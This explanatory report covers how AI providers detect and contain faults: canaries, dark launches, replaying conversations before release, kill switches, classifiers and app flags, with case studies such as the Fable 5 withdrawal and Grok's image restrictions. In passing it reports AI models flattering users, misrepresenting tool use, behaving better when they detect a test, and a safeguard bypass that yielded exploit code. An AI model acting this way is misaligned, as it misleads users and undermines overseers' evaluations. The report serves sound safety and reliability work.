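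Canaries work best with measurements that stay nearly constant when the service is healthy and change sharply when it isn't. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide from the open-source deployment system Spinnaker, recommends latency (how long responses take), errors, and saturation (how close the system is to full capacity). Spotify says a canary is large enough to reveal effects such as a fivefold rise in crashes or a 200-millisecond delay, but too small to reveal subtler ones. Google suggests starting with a small canary that checks for crashes and failed requests, then moving to larger stages.

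A harmful answer from an AI model can pass all of these checks, because it arrives on time and the server records a successful request. The provider could count the answers that a classifier labels as harmful, but for rare harms the count will usually be zero in a small canary. Davidovič and Beyer report that their service's comparisons work extremely badly when a measurement is normally zero. If the control has no harmful answers and the canary has one, the relative increase is infinite, even though that one answer could be due to chance.

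Automatic analysis can also become too tolerant. Google's service uses past results to classify which failures are normal for a system, so if staff keep retrying a dangerous change, the service will eventually stop flagging it.

### Dark launches

Facebook used a dark launch in 2008 to prepare for Chat, which about 70 million people would receive almost overnight. The hardest part was notifying each user which friends were online, according to an engineer's account published by Facebook (2008). In the simplest design, the number of notifications depends on friends per user, multiplied by users online and by how often they come and go. Users had hundreds of friends on average, and several million were online at peak times.

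A small percentage rollout would have been a poor test of this load. If Facebook had given Chat to a random 1% of users, a user with 200 friends would have had about two friends to chat with. Since 1% of users would each have received about 1% of the notices they would get at full release, the servers would have handled about one ten-thousandth of the full number.

Before releasing Chat, Facebook made its ordinary pages connect to the chat servers, look up which friends were online and simulate sending messages, without showing anything on the screen. Letuchy's *Erlang at Facebook* dates the start of this test to February 2008, the first real message to April 6 and the release to all users to April 23. Adweek's *Facebook Chat* reports that employees got the visible feature first, followed by school networks, geographical networks and finally everyone. Releasing it to whole networks probably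 meant that early users had friends to talk to.

An AI provider can dark-launch a new model or classifier by sending it copies of real requests and logging its outputs, while users still get answers from the old system. Google calls copying traffic this way "teeing".

Dark launches suit classifiers particularly well. Suppose a new input classifier would block 0.5% of ten million daily requests, or 50,000. If the company's privacy rules allowed it, staff could read a random sample of 500 and estimate how many of the 50,000 were harmless. If the classifier was too strict, they could adjust it before it blocked any requests.

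Dark-launching a large model is more expensive because both models have to process each copied request, so a provider may copy only a small share of traffic. Agents are harder still, because an agent working on a copied request could send the same email or make the same payment a second time. The provider has to disable the tools that take such actions or simulate their responses. Google also warns that the two systems can affect each other. If they share a cache, for example, the new system may look faster than it is because the old one has already stored the answers.

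In a dark launch, users never see the new model's outputs, so they can't act on them, complain about them or rate them. The log might show that the model praised a foolish business plan, but not whether the user would have invested in it. The user's next message is a reply to the old model, so the conversation never develops as it would have with the new one. A new model that flattered people slightly in each answer might encourage a user a great deal over twenty messages, but this effect couldn't build up while the less flattering old model was shaping the conversation.

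### How long a rare harm can go unnoticed

Suppose a new model gives a certain harmful answer in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n conversations contain no such answer is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the provider needs this to fall to 5%, which happens when pn is about 3. So:

conversations needed ≈ 3 / p

If p is 1 in 100,000, the provider needs about 300,000 conversations. For a product with 100 million conversations a day, a 1% canary covers a million a day and reaches 300,000 in about 7 hours.

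But somebody also has to recognize the case as harmful. Most users don't report bad answers, and some don't realize an answer is bad. If the provider recognizes only 2% of cases, it needs fifty times as many conversations, or 15 million. The canary would then have to run for about 15 days, during which about 150 harmful cases would occur.

| Harm rate | Share of cases recognized | Conversations needed | Time with a 1% canary | Expected cases by then |
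|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 3,000 | 4 minutes | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 300,000 | 7 hours | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 15 million | 15 days | 150 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 30 million | 30 days | 3 |

The last column depends only on the share of cases recognized. If the provider released the model to everyone, it would reach 15 million conversations in under four hours, and the same 150 cases would occur. A canary therefore reduces the number of people harmed after the provider recognizes the first case, but not before, at least when recognition depends on the number of cases. If staff need a day to investigate and withdraw the model, about 10 more cases would occur with the canary and 1,000 with the full release.

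A single case also doesn't show that the new model is worse, because the old one may have made the same mistake. Suppose the old model gave the harmful answer in 1 in 100,000 conversations and the new one gives it twice as often. In one day of a 1% canary, the provider should expect 10 cases if the rate hasn't changed and 20 if it has doubled. An alarm set at 16 cases would detect the doubling about 84% of the time, and would go off about 5% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. This again assumes that the provider recognizes every case. If it recognized only 2% of them, the same comparison would take 50 days.

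These calculations treat each conversation as an independent draw from the product's normal traffic. Hash bucketing selects canary users at random but keeps the same users in the canary from day to day. If a harm mostly affects a small number of vulnerable users, a million conversations with the same group will reveal less than a million with different people. A seven-hour canary may also miss what people do at other times of day.

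### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that affected about as small a share of requests as a typical canary and lasted for weeks. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's software began mistakenly sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests.

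At first, the fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, which divides requests among servers, unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next ones would probably go there too. Some people got repeated bad answers while others had no trouble. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

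Two more faults appeared in late August, both on servers with Google's TPU chips. On August 25, a faulty setting caused some models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or to make obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the setting on September 2. The other fault appeared when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word and removed an older workaround. The workaround had been hiding a bug in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips. Without it, the software sometimes discarded the most probable next word. The bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

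Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and says it normally deployed changes to small canary groups first. But its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Because three faults overlapped, the complaints didn't point to one cause. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

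The company deployed a fix for the routing fault on September 4, but it took up to two weeks to reach every platform.

| Where customers used Sonnet 4 | Largest share of requests affected | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | 16% | September 16 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | September 16 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% | September 18 |

In a public notice that Willison (2025) quoted on September 9, Anthropic described the fault as resolved and gave September 4 as its end date. To know when a provider has fixed or withdrawn something everywhere, customers need the date the last platform received the change.

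For the first 24 days, the routing fault affected few requests, which protected most users but also helped to hide the fault. If the 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted got answers 20% worse by some measure of quality, the average for all Sonnet 4 requests would have fallen by only 0.16%. In a planned canary, staff would have compared that 0.8% with the rest, but here they didn't know there were two groups. Measuring answer quality separately for each type of server might have revealed the difference.

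Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the live service. It also planned better tools for investigating users' complaints. Small, uneven faults were still a problem in spring 2026, when three changes to Claude Code each affected a different slice of traffic, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

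### Harms that a canary misses

A one-day canary can catch crashes and delays, which show up quickly and which companies already measure, but it will end before many harms from AI models appear. For example, a user might become dependent on a chatbot over several months, or code written by an agent might fail weeks after the programmer accepted it.

A harm that people enjoy is even harder to catch, because it can improve the measurements. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's A/B tests. Longer tests would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion, unless it had also started to measure sycophancy.

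A soak period, a minimum time that a change must stay at each stage even if the metrics look good, can catch harms that appear slowly. Many companies don't want to wait that long. Google advises against running several canaries at once because they can interfere with each other. A company following that advice couldn't give each update a 15-day soak if it updates its model every two weeks. The wait also achieves little unless somebody is looking for the harm.

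Volunteers who agree to test a new model can help with this, because the provider can ask them to report anything odd. Suppose 50,000 volunteers each have ten conversations a day and report 20% of harmful cases, compared with the 2% recognized in the earlier example. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the provider would have a 95% chance of receiving a report within three days, after about 15 cases. But volunteers are probably more experienced than the average user, and they may rarely have the kinds of conversation in which the model does the most harm.

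AI companies seem to publish little about how large their rollout stages are or how long they last. Anthropic's head of growth did give a figure for a commercial change, describing it as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has published much more about a test it now runs before releasing a model to any users.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Deployment simulation resembles a dark launch but uses past conversations instead of live ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use software to remove identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. Another model checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user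 about its use of tools. The share of bad answers is used to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the rise or fall 84% of the time. For the types of forbidden content that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. The existing tests use prompts that have caused trouble before, so they measure how a model handles difficult requests but not how often users will make them.

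Forecasts of exact rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures. Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had hardly changed, but the simulation did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 that had changed substantially.

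The simulation also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, which they expect to be able to reduce.

Replayed real conversations are also hard for models to recognize as a test, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from an evaluation, it flagged 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones, compared with nearly 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

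Agents need an extra step because an unreleased agent could do real damage on live systems. OpenAI used a second model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. To make the simulation more realistic, it gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the rate was only 11.6%.

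The simulation still has the main weakness of a dark launch, because no user responds to the new model's answer. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' predictions of how often the model would misbehave, but they were not trying to predict what users would do afterwards. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still uses deliberately difficult tests for rare but serious dangers.

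Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate such dangers from a small test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a thousand attempts. The researchers therefore estimate q, the probability that a particular query will produce the harmful behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises as q rises. Among the highest scores, the share S of queries that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line when plotted as a logarithm:

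log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the most dangerous of n queries, and n can be much larger than the number of queries in the test.

In one study, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecast for the most dangerous query was too low 34% of the time, which could lead a provider to release a model that it should have held back. Staff also have to choose in advance which behaviour to forecast, and test for it with queries like the ones users will send.

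## What a provider can switch off separately

If testing and a gradual rollout both miss a fault, the provider has to decide how much of the product to turn off. It can switch off one part alone only if a flag or filter can stop requests for that part separately. It can limit the shutdown to certain users only if it has information that identifies them. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it turned the models off for everyone.

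### The levers, from coarse to fine

| What the provider turns off | Where the gate is | How clean the cut is | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole service | The gateway in front of everything else | Clean | Everything, including features that worked well |
| One model | The orchestration layer's list of available models | Clean | Programs that request the model by name stop working |
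| One model version | The same list | Clean, if another version is running | The behaviour they wrote their prompts for |
| One modality (images, voice or video) | The link to the system that makes or reads that kind of file | Clean | Every harmless use of it |
| One tool (browsing, running code, memory, connectors to outside accounts) | The list of tools the model can call, and the code that runs them | Clean for the tool, less so for what people did with it | Tasks that need the tool, including half-finished ones |
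| One system-prompt instruction | The code that assembles the prompt | Uncertain, because the model may not behave as intended | Sometimes, unrelated behaviour that the wording affected |
| One topic | A classifier on the input, the output or both | Statistical | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones |
| Access for one region, plan, account or pattern of use | The account and access checks | As good as the provider's information about its users | Access, if the provider has misidentified them |

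Limits on who has access combine with all the other levers, so a provider could turn off voice for free accounts in one country.

Broad switches work even when nobody knows exactly what is wrong, but they may also stop functions that people depend on. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* describes a large broker-dealer that added a language-processing platform to its system for reviewing emails. Employees had spent months agreeing on the words and phrases to flag. One of the platform's capabilities went beyond that list, and the system flagged millions of items, far more than the staff could check. The company shut the system down, but it still had to review the emails for possible violations. If it had been able to turn off only the new capability, it could have kept using the approved list.

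A provider switches off a model by disabling a name on a list, and several names can refer to the same model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models in the June case, share one underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic can withdraw either and keep the other. But if the fault is in the underlying model, Anthropic has to disable both names and any aliases that point to them.

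Modalities are easy to switch off separately because software can recognise a picture or voice recording by its file type, without analysing its content. Tools are also easy, because the model has to call each one by name and the orchestration layer has to run it. The provider should remove the tool from the list given to the model and also block it in the orchestration layer. Removing it from the list keeps it out of new conversations, but an agent that started an hour earlier may still have the old list.

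Even when a provider switches off a feature cleanly, the model may have other ways to do the same thing. With the image generator off, a model can still write code that draws a simple picture. With browsing off, an agent that can run code may be able to use it to fetch web pages, unless the provider has also blocked that code's internet access. Memory needs two flags, one for saving new memories and one for using existing ones. If the provider only switches off saving, a harmful memory that is already stored will continue to affect the model's answers.

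Business customers often have their own switches for tools and connectors, but these may do less than their names imply. TechTarget warns that a company can hide an AI assistant from its staff while the software continues to process their data. In April 2026 Google gave its Gemini assistant access by default to Workspace customers' email, files, chats and calendars. The feature went live within one to three days of the announcement. Turning off a single data source can take up to 48 hours.

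A provider that removes a system-prompt instruction knows exactly which words it has removed, but not what the model will do without them. For example, OpenAI's edit to the GPT-4o prompt reduced the flattery but did not remove what caused it.

### Why a topic has no switch of its own

These two checks show the difference between stopping a tool and stopping a topic:

```
if tool_name == "web_search": refuse
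if weapons_classifier(text) > 0.8: refuse
```

The first compares two names, which either match or don't. The second needs a judgement about meaning, because a question about growing dangerous bacteria and one about baking bread both arrive as text and go to the same model. People can also ask for the same thing in countless ways. The classifier therefore gives each text a score, and the software refuses those above a threshold. This method will sometimes block a harmless request (a false positive) and sometimes miss a harmful one.

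Experts can find these judgements difficult too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist and a poisoner might word a request for help with such work identically.

Suppose a product gets ten million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are for dangerous help with some topic. The table shows what a classifier might do at three thresholds.

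| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, blocks 0.1% of harmless requests) | 800 | 200 | 10,000 | 7.4% |
| Medium (catches 95%, blocks 1%) | 950 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict (catches 99%, blocks 5%) | 990 | 10 | 500,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the strict one stops 40 more harmful requests a day and blocks 400,000 more harmless ones. Most blocked requests are harmless at every setting because harmful ones are rare. A better classifier would stop more harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones, but the provider can't get one by changing a flag.

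The false positives are also concentrated among a small group of users. If 200,000 of the day's requests concern biology and nearly all the false positives are among them, the medium threshold blocks about half the biology questions. Students and doctors would find the product almost useless for biology, while most other users would notice nothing.

Somebody can also get past a classifier by rewording a blocked request, which doesn't work if the provider has disconnected the tool. At the medium threshold, each harmful request has a 5% chance of getting through, so 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because a rewording often fails for the same reason as the original. The provider may also notice an account that sets off the classifier 20 times.

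Behavioural faults, such as flattery or deception, are usually harder to filter than topics, because they can occur in a conversation about anything. A classifier meant to detect that a model has overpraised a business plan, for example, would need some estimate of the plan's quality. The provider will often have to change the prompt or replace the model instead.

### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a setting that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, a step the company calls a fallback. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic feared that it might help somebody develop a biological weapon. A student with a harmless question still got an answer, though probably a worse one than Fable 5 would have given.

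Anthropic includes a "safety margin" in such filters, blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get past. It argues that waiting for a precise filter, instead of using a broad one, would have delayed everyone else's access to Fable 5 by weeks or months.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments and retrained it on new examples. The size of the reduction suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped questions the company was willing to answer. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests, which is a weaker assurance than it could give about a disconnected tool.

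Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic has a programme that verifies life scientists and gives them access to some of its other models with looser biology filters. The company can check exactly whether someone is verified, so it doesn't have to guess their purpose from the wording of a question.

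### Which users a provider can single out

Some targeting attributes are more reliable than others.

| Attribute | Where it usually comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account or organization | The login, or the key that a customer's program sends | One key may serve thousands of people |
| Plan | The provider's billing records | A billing error can lock out paying customers |
| Country | The network address or payment details | Travellers, and people who disguise their location |
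| Age | A stated birthday, or a prediction from behaviour | Teenagers who claim to be adults, and adults whom the software takes for teenagers |
| Pattern of use | Logs of past requests | Honest heavy users can resemble abusers |
| Nationality | Often nowhere | An address or a language is a poor substitute |

A billing error can make a model unavailable. On July 17, 2026, Anthropic's systems mistakenly required usage credits for Fable 5, which prevented users from selecting it in several products. According to status updates copied by the outage tracker Pingoru (2026), Anthropic applied a fix within 16 minutes of opening the incident but told users they might have to restart their apps to get the model back.

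Meta suspended a feature by age, which is a less certain attribute. Its apps include a general AI assistant and AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026 Meta announced that it was "temporarily pausing" teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use the assistant. According to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), which Meta updated with the announcement, the pause covers anyone who has given a teenager's birthday, as well as people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software flags as suspected teenagers.

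The characters have their own gate, so Meta could switch them off without switching off the assistant. Separating teenagers from adults is a statistical problem, like separating topics. Suppose 50 million users claim to be adults and two million of them are teenagers. If the software recognises 80% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 2% of the adults, 1.6 million teenagers lose access to the characters and 400,000 keep it. Another 960,000 adults lose access by mistake. Meta could let these adults prove their age, but they would have to hand over more personal information.

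The pause was to begin "in the coming weeks", so Meta was not using this as an emergency switch. Character.AI, whose main product is conversation with AI characters, also allowed a transition period when it ended open-ended chat for users under 18. According to Fortune (2025), it announced the change in late October 2025 and set November 25 as the deadline. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit in steps. It also introduced a new system for checking ages. A gradual reduction gives people time to adjust to losing something they use every day, but any harm the feature does continues for a few more weeks.

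### Restricting Grok's pictures

In January 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, restricted only image generation in its chatbot, Grok. Users of Musk's social network X had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok had been posting the results. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire". About 2% of those people appeared to be minors.

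xAI first used a limit by plan. On January 9, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. But the standalone Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The restriction covered one route to the image generator and left another open, which a check in front of the generator itself could have prevented.

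*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes two more restrictions that X announced on January 14. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X would also block all users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal. X was therefore controlling one feature by subscription plan, region and content. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok altogether, which also cut off people who used it for harmless purposes.

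Judging content was the weakest of these controls. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted that several reports suggested the editing block was not yet working. Nine journalists then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and it continued to make sexualized images of people even when told that those people had not consented. The restrictions still had some effect, since Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of these images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. xAI could have stopped the sexualized images more reliably by turning off image generation everywhere, but users would also have lost harmless images.

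### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

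On June 12, Anthropic received a US government export control directive covering Fable 5 and one other model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled the two models for every customer, while its other models stayed available.

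The developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when his access to Fable 5 ended by running a script that sent it the word "hi" about once a minute through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 12:50 am on June 13, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). That time is apparently in UTC, so it would be 8:50 pm on June 12 in the eastern United States.

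| Eastern Time, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive |
| June 12, about 8:50 pm | The status page announces the suspension |
| June 12, 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Claude's app and in Claude Code |
| June 12, 9:57 pm | Willison's last successful API request |
| June 12, 9:59 pm | Willison's next request fails |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
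| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Willison's API access therefore lasted 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived, and more than an hour after the public notice. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later. A flag change can reach every server within seconds, so Anthropic probably spent most of this time reading the order, deciding how to comply and preparing the shut-off.

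Anthropic also had to involve the cloud companies that offer its models. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company didn't block only foreign nationals because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would have cut off Americans overseas and missed foreign nationals in the United States. Asking users to state their nationality would have been quick, but anyone could have lied. Checking hundreds of millions of users' passports would have taken far longer than an evening.

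For many requests, Anthropic could not have asked the actual user about their nationality. If a bank in New York builds an internal tool on Claude, requests from all its employees may arrive under the bank's key. The bank might know its employees' nationalities, but it would have to build its own access check to use that information. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the restriction could also apply to autonomous agents and to any system that passes text to the models.

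Mythos 5 returned first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic could check whether an organization was on the approved list, and it could bring back Mythos 5 without Fable 5 because each had its own gate.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the method in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The software sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model came back slightly less useful to some legitimate users.

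This classifier was a much narrower control than the shut-off, but Anthropic could not have used it on June 12. Nobody had trained it yet, and it would not have satisfied the order, which concerned who used the models, not what they asked for. If the government had ordered Anthropic to stop the method itself, the company might have kept Fable 5 running with a cruder filter, such as one that blocked all requests to find software flaws. Many programmers would have been unable to use the model for part of their work, but everyone else could have kept using it as before.

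People disagree about whether the danger justified either measure. Anthropic tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reports that many could find the same vulnerabilities. It objected to "recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought the company had invited the order by describing its models as very dangerous.

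### What API customers see when a model disappears

Companies that build products on an API often "pin" a model version, meaning their programs request it by its exact name. Pinning protects them from unannounced model changes, but it also makes their programs depend on a name the provider can remove.

When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, Willison's script received error 404, the code for something that doesn't exist. The error message said that Fable 5 was not available, told the customer to use Opus 4.8 and linked to Anthropic's statement. Anthropic did not redirect the request to Opus 4.8, although it does so when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5. A person reading the message would know what to do, but a program not written to handle this error would stop working. Many programs automatically retry after a temporary server fault, which would not have helped here because the model stayed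 unavailable for more than two weeks.

The failure also spread to customers of Anthropic's customers. Netlify, which hosts websites, runs a gateway that passes its users' requests to AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) copies Netlify's warning that requests to Fable 5 were failing, posted at 08:25 UTC on June 13, over six hours after Willison's access ended. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on June 15, although Fable 5 didn't return until about two weeks later.

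A customer can prepare by programming a fallback that sends a request to a second model when the first returns an error. The product then stays up, but the second model may respond differently to the same prompt. For instance, an agent that relied on Fable 5 for a long programming task might get stuck halfway with a less capable model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check before switching whether their own policies and their promises to customers allow the substitute. It also recommends looking for aliases and routing rules that still lead to the suspended model, including those of outside vendors, who might keep sending requests there until the customer tells them to stop.

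## Installed apps and on-device models

Fable 5 disappeared from apps without users installing an update, because every request had to pass through a server that Anthropic or one of its partners controlled. Providers have less control over software on users' phones and computers. How quickly they can stop a fault depends on whether it is in a hosted model, the app's code or a model stored on the device.

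### Where the fault lies

| Location of the fault | Example | Fastest remedy | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model that an installed app calls | A chat app whose image generator runs on the provider's servers | The server refuses the requests | Very little |
| The app's own code, or a prompt stored in the app | A coding agent that discards its record of what it was doing | A flag in the app, or a new version | Devices that haven't fetched the flag or installed the update |
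| A model that runs on the device | A phone that writes false summaries of the news | A flag, a new version, or removal of the model | The same, and the feature also works offline |

With a hosted model, the age of the app hardly matters, because the server can refuse requests from any version.

If the fault is in the app itself, the server can refuse the app's requests, but this also stops everything else the app does with the model. If requests include the app's version number, the server can refuse only those from faulty versions, so that people have to update before they can continue. This is excessive for a minor fault, and it has no effect on code that runs without contacting the server.

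An on-device model can keep producing harmful outputs for as long as somebody uses the device, unless the app contains a switch or the owner installs an update.

One product can combine hosted and on-device models. Using a diagnostic log on a Mac, boberito (2025) found in *IQ Check* that nearly every AI feature in Apple Intelligence could use both the device and Apple's servers. Only image generation and the notification features seemed to run entirely on the device.

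### How a new flag value reaches a phone

A flag can turn off a feature in an installed app only after the app has fetched the flag's new value and started using it. Google's Firebase service, which lets developers change an app's settings remotely, makes apps wait at least 12 hours between fetches by default. Firebase (2026) recommends fetching every 12 to 24 hours and applying the new values the next time the app starts.

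Suppose a user opens an app at about eight every morning, the app fetches its settings every 24 hours, and the provider turns off a feature at nine on Monday. On Tuesday the app starts with Monday's saved values, so the feature is still on, and it fetches the new values in the background. They take effect on Wednesday morning, about 47 hours after the change. If the user opens the app five minutes early on Tuesday, 24 hours won't have passed since the last fetch, so the app will fetch the new values on Wednesday and drop the feature on Thursday.

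Firebase advises this because apps start faster with saved values, and fewer fetches save battery and data. Fewer fetches also save money, as Firebase has been moving projects with more than 100,000 fetches a day to paid use since September 2026. An app with a million users who each open it ten times a day could make ten million daily fetches without saved values, or one million with a 24-hour interval. A developer who wants a faster switch may therefore have to pay for the extra fetches all year, even if nobody ever uses the switch.

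*MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Meta built for Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. When a user brings one of these apps to the foreground, the app fetches new settings if four hours have passed since the last fetch. It also fetches them each time it starts, but it doesn't wait for them, because waiting would add about 2.5 seconds to the start of Meta's largest app.

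Once the new values arrive, the app uses them for any setting it hasn't yet read. It keeps the old value of a setting it has already read until the next restart, so that a button doesn't change colour while somebody is using it. This rule delays a kill switch that the app reads at startup, possibly for days, because phones can leave an app paused in the background that long without restarting it.

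In normal operation, about 99.7% of the settings that Meta's largest Android app reads match the values on the server. But most settings haven't changed recently, so this figure is a poor guide to how fast an emergency change would spread. To measure that speed, the researchers changed one setting that the app reads immediately after starting and recorded how many reads returned the new value.

| Method | New value after 4 hours | New value after 24 hours |
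|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fetching | 26% of reads | 85% of reads |
| Emergency push without a restart | 40% | 92% |
| Emergency push with a forced restart | Nearly 100% (inferred) | Nearly 100% (inferred) |

An emergency push notifies the affected phones, which then request the new value and an instruction for what to do with it. The strongest instruction restarts the app immediately, even if someone is using it. Guo and colleagues inferred the last row from the design and from tests on their own phones, because they didn't want to interrupt real users. Meta uses emergency pushes about once a quarter, nearly always with a restart. A phone that is off or offline still doesn't get the new value until it reconnects.

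Meta tests an ordinary change on 0.5% of users for 30 minutes and then on 50% for four hours before releasing it to everyone. Over one month, the company ran 81,014 of these tests and caught 15 bugs, all at the 50% stage. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the variety of phones and old Android versions, since many bugs appear on only a few of them. A 1% canary that works well on a provider's own servers may therefore miss faults in an app.

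An app's code can also prevent a flag from suspending a feature. A newly installed app has no saved flag values, so if its first fetch fails, it uses the defaults compiled into it, which only a new version can change. Older versions may lack the flag, so changing its value has no effect on them.

### What the app stores allow

When flags can't stop a fault, the developer has to send out a corrected version, usually through an app store. Apple and Google both let developers release an update in stages, but neither store's staged release removes an update from phones that already have it.

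| | Apple's phased release | Google Play's staged rollout |
|---|---|---|
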